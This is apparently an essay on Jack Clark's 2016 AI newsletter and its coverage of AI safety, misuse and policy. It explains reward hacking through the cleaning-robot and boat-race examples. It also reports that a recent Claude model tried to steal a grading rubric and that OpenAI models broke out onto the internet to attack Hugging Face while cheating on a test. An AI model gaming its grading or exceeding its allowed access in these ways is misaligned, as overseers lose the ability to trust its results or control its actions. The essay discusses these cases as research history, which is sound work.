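Clark mentioned OpenAI in the newsletter before he told readers he was going to work there. In Issue 2, he announced online question sessions with Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI and with Google's Brain team. In Issue 3, he quoted Goodfellow's view that the difficulty of interpreting neural networks shouldn't slow their adoption. If Clark had already accepted the job, as Barr's account implies, he should have told readers, though neither item did much to promote OpenAI.

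From Issue 4 onwards, Clark was open about his connection to OpenAI. He usually wrote "we" when he meant OpenAI, and he noted that Quiter was a contractor there. He could also be critical of it. In Issue 17, he reported that Fei-Fei Li was leaving Stanford for a full-time job at Google, and worried that companies were hiring so many professors that too few would be left to train the next generation. He added that OpenAI was "guilty of this as well" and named Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley as an example. This was a mild criticism of something every large laboratory did, but Clark volunteered it while he was OpenAI's communications director.

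Clark gave rivals plenty of space, even when announcing Universe. He called that item a "protocol break" because he normally put OpenAI's news in its own section at the bottom. He also named five competing projects from Facebook, DeepMind and Microsoft, and cheered DeepMind's plan to release its code. These projects are his best evidence that environments were becoming important. His other evidence, the amount of time OpenAI had spent building Universe, shows only that OpenAI believed they were.

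Clark was usually good at spotting the limits of what other labs announced, but he was less critical of OpenAI's own claims. In Issue 15 he warned that LipNet, a lip-reading program, had learned from simple sentences with a limited vocabulary. He wanted to see Microsoft's record-breaking speech recogniser tested on real-world recordings, and in Issue 7 he called DeepMind's speech generator "bloody expensive" to run. But his description of Universe repeats the opening line of OpenAI's announcement almost word for word. He gave no results from agents trained in it, and didn't mention that many of its environments weren't yet ready for training.

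## What did the newsletter say about AI safety, misuse and policy?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known AI safety paper of that year, came out on 21 June, six weeks before Issue 1. It is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when people design a machine learning system badly. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Clark covered the paper for Bloomberg. He didn't name it in any 2016 issue of the newsletter, but in December he alluded to its main example, a cleaning robot.

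### Five problems with a cleaning robot

The robot in the example cleans an office, and the authors described five ways it could go wrong.

- Side effects: The robot earns its reward for cleaning, so it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Its designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything in the building that it shouldn't damage.
- Reward hacking: The designers reward the robot when it finds no mess. It can earn the full reward by disabling its own vision, or by covering the mess with something it can't see through.
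- Scalable oversight: The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a phone that someone has dropped. It can't ask people about every object, so it has to learn the right behaviour from occasional answers.
- Safe exploration: A robot that learns by trial and error should try out different ways of mopping, but it shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: The robot learned its habits in an office, and some of them might be dangerous on a factory floor.

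Side effects and reward hacking come from writing down the wrong reward function. More training won't help, because the system only gets better at earning the wrong reward. The problem of scalable oversight arises when designers can recognise good behaviour but can't check for it often enough. Safe exploration and distributional shift can be problems even when the reward function is right, and they also arise outside robotics. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which announced the paper, gave the example of an image classifier that should show it is unsure when given an unfamiliar kind of picture.

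The paper is most useful on why the obvious remedies fail. To prevent side effects, a designer might subtract points for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. But the robot would then lose points for changes other people made, so it would have a reason to stop them moving the chairs. The designer could avoid this by comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still can also do harm, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer could also penalise the robot for how much control it has over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory. But that measure gives a button that cuts the power to a million homes a value of one bit, the same as an ordinary light switch.

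Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, announced the paper for Google and complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper was also an attempt to make the subject respectable. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, one of them, evidently Olah, calls it "almost a kind of political project" and recalls talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He thinks the choice of problems hasn't held up that well, and values the paper more for showing that credible people at several institutions took safety seriously. That judgment seems too harsh on reward hacking, which is a much bigger practical problem in 2026 than it was in 2016.

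### Clark meets Amodei

In the same conversation, Clark says that, if he remembers correctly, he met Dario Amodei at a conference in 2015 and tried to interview him, which involved Google's press office. He also confirms that he wrote a story about "Concrete Problems". The paper came out the year after the conference, so the meeting and the story were separate events. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed Bloomberg among the outlets that covered the paper, and Clark's story was probably the one headlined "Google Tackles Challenge of How to Build an Honest Robot". By August 2016 both men were on OpenAI's staff list.

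At the end of that month, the Future of Life Institute (2016) published an interview with Amodei by Seth Baum, who studies AI risk and policy. Baum brought up the difficulty of knowing whom to hold legally liable if an AI system causes harm that neither the company nor its programmers wanted. Clark didn't discuss liability for accidents in the newsletter that year.

### Seven items in 23 issues

The newsletter's 22 regular issues of 2016 and the special Issue 19.5 contain about 230 items, of which only seven, or 3%, are about AI safety. These are the joke about MIRI in Issue 1, one item each in Issues 2, 3, 5 and 12, and two in Issue 22. Including items on bias, privacy, fakes, surveillance and military AI would raise the share to roughly a tenth, depending on how items are classified.

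Most of the seven are very short. In Issue 2, Clark quoted Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who thought the leading AI companies should develop joint guidelines on openness. Clark didn't discuss what makes this a hard question, which is that publishing research lets outsiders check it but also gives its methods to people who might misuse them. In Issue 5, he reported that Stuart Russell would lead a new Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which would try to ensure that advanced AI systems act in line with human values. In Issue 12, he linked to Krakovna's account of the safety sessions at OpenAI's conference.

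Clark changed his emphasis on interpretability, which means working out why a neural network produced a particular answer. In Issue 3, Goodfellow argued against letting the problem slow adoption. He compared neural networks with people, who, according to evidence from psychology, often give reasons for their decisions that aren't the real ones. That's a fair point about explanations, but a court can still question a person and hold them responsible. Clark noted that some European data protection rules already looked likely to clash with opaque systems. By Issue 22, he was writing that wider use of AI would require "fully interpretable systems", especially where lives were at stake, as with self-driving cars. Companies have since put driverless taxis on city streets without meeting that standard.

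### The boat that wouldn't finish the race

The first item that showed readers what safety researchers were worried about appeared in Issue 22, on 27 December. In the headline, someone tells HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, that nobody cleans a room that way. Clark wrote that computers tend to interpret instructions in "the most literal and obtuse possible manner", and linked to a short post that "we" had written at OpenAI. He didn't mention that he and Amodei had written the post.

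OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, dated 21 December 2016, describes an experiment in Universe with a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race, and included the game in an internal test of how well agents learned racing games.

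The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way.

To use made-up numbers, suppose a boat hits 20 targets in a two-minute race, while a boat circling the lagoon hits three every 15 seconds. In two minutes the circling boat hits 24, which is 20% more. The training procedure correctly made high-scoring behaviour more likely, but it was a mistake to treat the score as a measure of racing.

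DeepMind (2020) used the boat to explain reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal as well as at the end. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless the extra rewards are "potential-based". For these, a programmer gives each position s a value Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course. In the simplest version, the agent earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s) when it moves from s to s′. A boat that advances 50 metres earns 50 points, then loses all 50 if it circles back, so circling earns nothing. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in 1999. The method suits a racecourse, where progress is easy to measure, but nobody has a similar number for how well a robot has cleaned an office without disturbing people.

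Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies. An agent could imitate people playing the game, learn from people's judgements of its performance, or train on many similar games and infer that finishing usually matters. They also pointed out that the last approach could mislead an agent, which might learn from racing games that driving off the road brings little penalty and wrongly apply that lesson where the stakes are higher. Human feedback became the most important of the three. One of the founders in Anthropic's conversation says that using it on language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up" at OpenAI.

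The post stayed relevant longer than most of what Clark published that year. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) cited it for a problem the paper calls reward gaming, and introduced small test environments for this and other safety problems. Existing learning algorithms got quite good at collecting the visible reward but failed the tests where that reward was a poor guide to what the designers wanted.

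Reward hacking has since become more elaborate. Rogero's (2026) report for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, started with the boat and went on to recent language models. He cited a finding from the testing organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a test called MirrorCode. The model tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric. Claude is made by Anthropic, which Clark and Amodei later co-founded. The boat found its lagoon by trial and error, whereas recent models often write out their plans to cheat before acting on them. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

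### Fake voices, pictures and articles

Clark gave more attention to people misusing AI than to AI going wrong by itself. In Issue 4, he described Face2Face, software that maps one person's expressions onto another person's face in a video, and predicted new kinds of propaganda, art and memes. Three weeks later, in Issue 7, he wrote that DeepMind's speech generator would make it easier to imitate well-known people, so propagandists could eventually produce a recording of Barack Obama calling for a universal basic income, or of another leader declaring war. The obstacle was cost, because the program had to process 16,000 data points for each second of audio, but he expected better hardware and software to lower it.

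In Issue 21, Clark made a "wager" that by December 2017 fake imagery, as well as fake written news, would dominate the world, and that fake video would come next. A year before that issue, the best AI-generated pictures had been blurry, and a dog was likely to have too many legs. Clark had since seen much better results from StackGAN, a program that draws pictures from captions.

In December 2017, the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" was using machine learning to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Clark was right that people outside research laboratories would soon be able to make convincing fakes. But fake imagery did not come close to dominating the news in 2017, and the fakes that first caused alarm were videos, which he had expected to come later. He had been thinking about propaganda, and didn't foresee that people would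 mostly use the technology to make sexual images of women without their consent.

Clark was less worried about text. In Issue 16, he wrote that AI was unlikely to produce articles and screenplays indistinguishable from human work in the short or medium term, because it would first have to connect words to knowledge of the world. OpenAI announced GPT-2 a little over two years later. One of Anthropic's founders remembers using it to write fake news articles and telling Amodei that it might have "huge policy implications". GPT-2 couldn't have written a passable screenplay, but a fake news article doesn't have to be that good to fool people who skim it.

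### Can a computer see criminality in a face?

Clark's angriest item, in Issue 17, was about researchers in Shanghai who had used deep learning to look for correlations between people's faces and whether they were criminals. Clark called this modern phrenology, after the nineteenth-century belief that the shape of a skull revealed a person's character. He saw "no merit to this paper whatsoever" and was mystified that nobody had warned the researchers not to publish it. He asked readers to write in if they thought he was wildly wrong, and offered to print their letters.

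A few of them did write, and Clark summarised their views in Issue 18 without quoting anyone. They thought researchers should be able to run an experiment that might be interesting, even if it seemed offensive. Clark replied that he would need the paper to give much more space to the ethical and moral context.

This reply conceded too much. A longer ethics section wouldn't have made the result more reliable, and there were good scientific reasons to doubt it. "Criminal" in such a study means someone the authorities have caught, and the photographs of criminals may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to faces, such as who took them.

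Clark described the same kind of error in Issue 29. Other researchers had claimed to predict a person's gender from the iris, but a new paper suggested that many of their programs had learned to spot mascara. Clark added a story, which he called apocryphal, about a military program that seemed to recognise Soviet tanks in satellite photographs. Every training photograph with a tank also had a cloud, so the program had learned to recognise clouds. The objection that a program had learned the wrong feature would have been harder for his readers to answer than the comparison with phrenology.

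### Surveillance and private data

In Issue 18, Clark reported that Britain had passed the Investigatory Powers Act, widely nicknamed the "snooper's charter". By his account, it forced internet providers to keep records of the websites everyone visited, though not the individual pages, for up to a year. He wrote that government agencies could use machine learning to group people by their habits and track changes in the national mood. He gave no evidence that any agency planned to do this, but it was a reasonable inference from the size of the records.

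Under the heading "AI as a glint in a tyrant's eye", Issue 21 covered DeepGlint, the Chinese surveillance start-up behind that week's short story. The company advertised software that could flag people who stayed too long in one spot or stood "abnormally close" to someone. Clark imagined combining it with lip-reading. He relied on a demonstration video and a machine translation of the company's website, so he described the product but not how well it worked or who had bought it.

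Clark was noticeably more trusting of DeepMind than of the state, whose snooper's charter he covered in the same issue, Issue 18. DeepMind had made a deal with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, to supply software to its doctors and eventually add machine learning. Clark wrote that any digitisation was good because much of the health service ran on paper, but that DeepMind would have to prove that such partnerships put patients first. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the details of 1.6 million patients.

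Issue 13 described a way to train a network on sensitive records, such as medical data, that was designed to stop outsiders from extracting those records. Nicolas Papernot of Penn State, Goodfellow and several Google researchers divided the records among several "teacher" networks, had the teachers vote on the right answer to each question, and added random noise to the votes. They then trained a "student" network on the results and released only the student. Any one patient's records affect only one teacher, so they barely change the vote, and someone who questions the student can learn little about that patient.

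### Washington

OpenAI testified to the US Senate on 30 November 2016, at a subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Clark announced the hearing in Issue 18. In Issue 19 he reported that Greg Brockman had testified for OpenAI and linked to the video and OpenAI's written submission, but he didn't say what Brockman had argued. In Issue 20 he wrote that another witness, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, had urged the United States to pay attention to how many engineers India and China were training.

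Brockman's views appeared in Issue 20 through an article in MIT Technology Review. He wanted governments and nonprofits to play a larger part in AI, because otherwise the expertise and infrastructure might end up inside one or a few companies. OpenAI was a nonprofit, so he was also arguing for organisations like his own. In 2019, OpenAI created a commercial arm to raise the money it needed.

Most of the policy coverage was about jobs. In Issue 15, Clark reported Elon Musk's view that automation would require some kind of universal basic income, and in Issue 22 he quoted the White House on the disruption AI would bring to millions of Americans' livelihoods. According to MIRI, the White House had also asked the public that summer for comments on "safety and control issues for AI", but Clark's policy items hardly touched on that subject.

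### The argument in Issue 29

Clark first discussed the safety debate at any length in February 2017, in Issue 29. He began with Stuart Russell, who feared people would take safety research seriously only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell said the arguments for ignoring the problem were so obviously flawed that they seemed to come from "a defensive reaction". He compared his critics to the famous physicists who had denied that nuclear physics could lead to nuclear weapons.

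Clark then presented the opposing view. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, described an "evil AI hype circle" in which people exaggerate the danger, the alarm attracts funding, and the funded work creates more alarm. He called this a massive misallocation of resources and thought it distracted from the more serious problem of people losing their jobs. Yann LeCun of Facebook had said in mid-2016 that people clever enough to build superhuman machines probably wouldn't be "stupid enough to give them infinite power to destroy humanity".

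Ng and Russell both mostly explained why their opponents held mistaken views, which doesn't settle whether the danger is real. LeCun did address the danger, but assumed an AI system would have only the power people chose to give it. Rogero describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test. Nobody had decided to let them do this, though it was far less serious than destroying humanity.

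Clark worried that AI safety provoked such strong emotions that people didn't look at the research. He listed some of it, including protecting programs from adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool them) and making sure cleaning robots "don't commit acts of vandalism to achieve a tidy home". He thought this work was reasonable because it would make ordinary AI systems more reliable. Ng could have agreed with that and still thought the talk of evil AI was hype, so Clark's list didn't answer him. The list also included logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Researchers at MIRI, the group Clark had made fun of in Issue 1, developed it.
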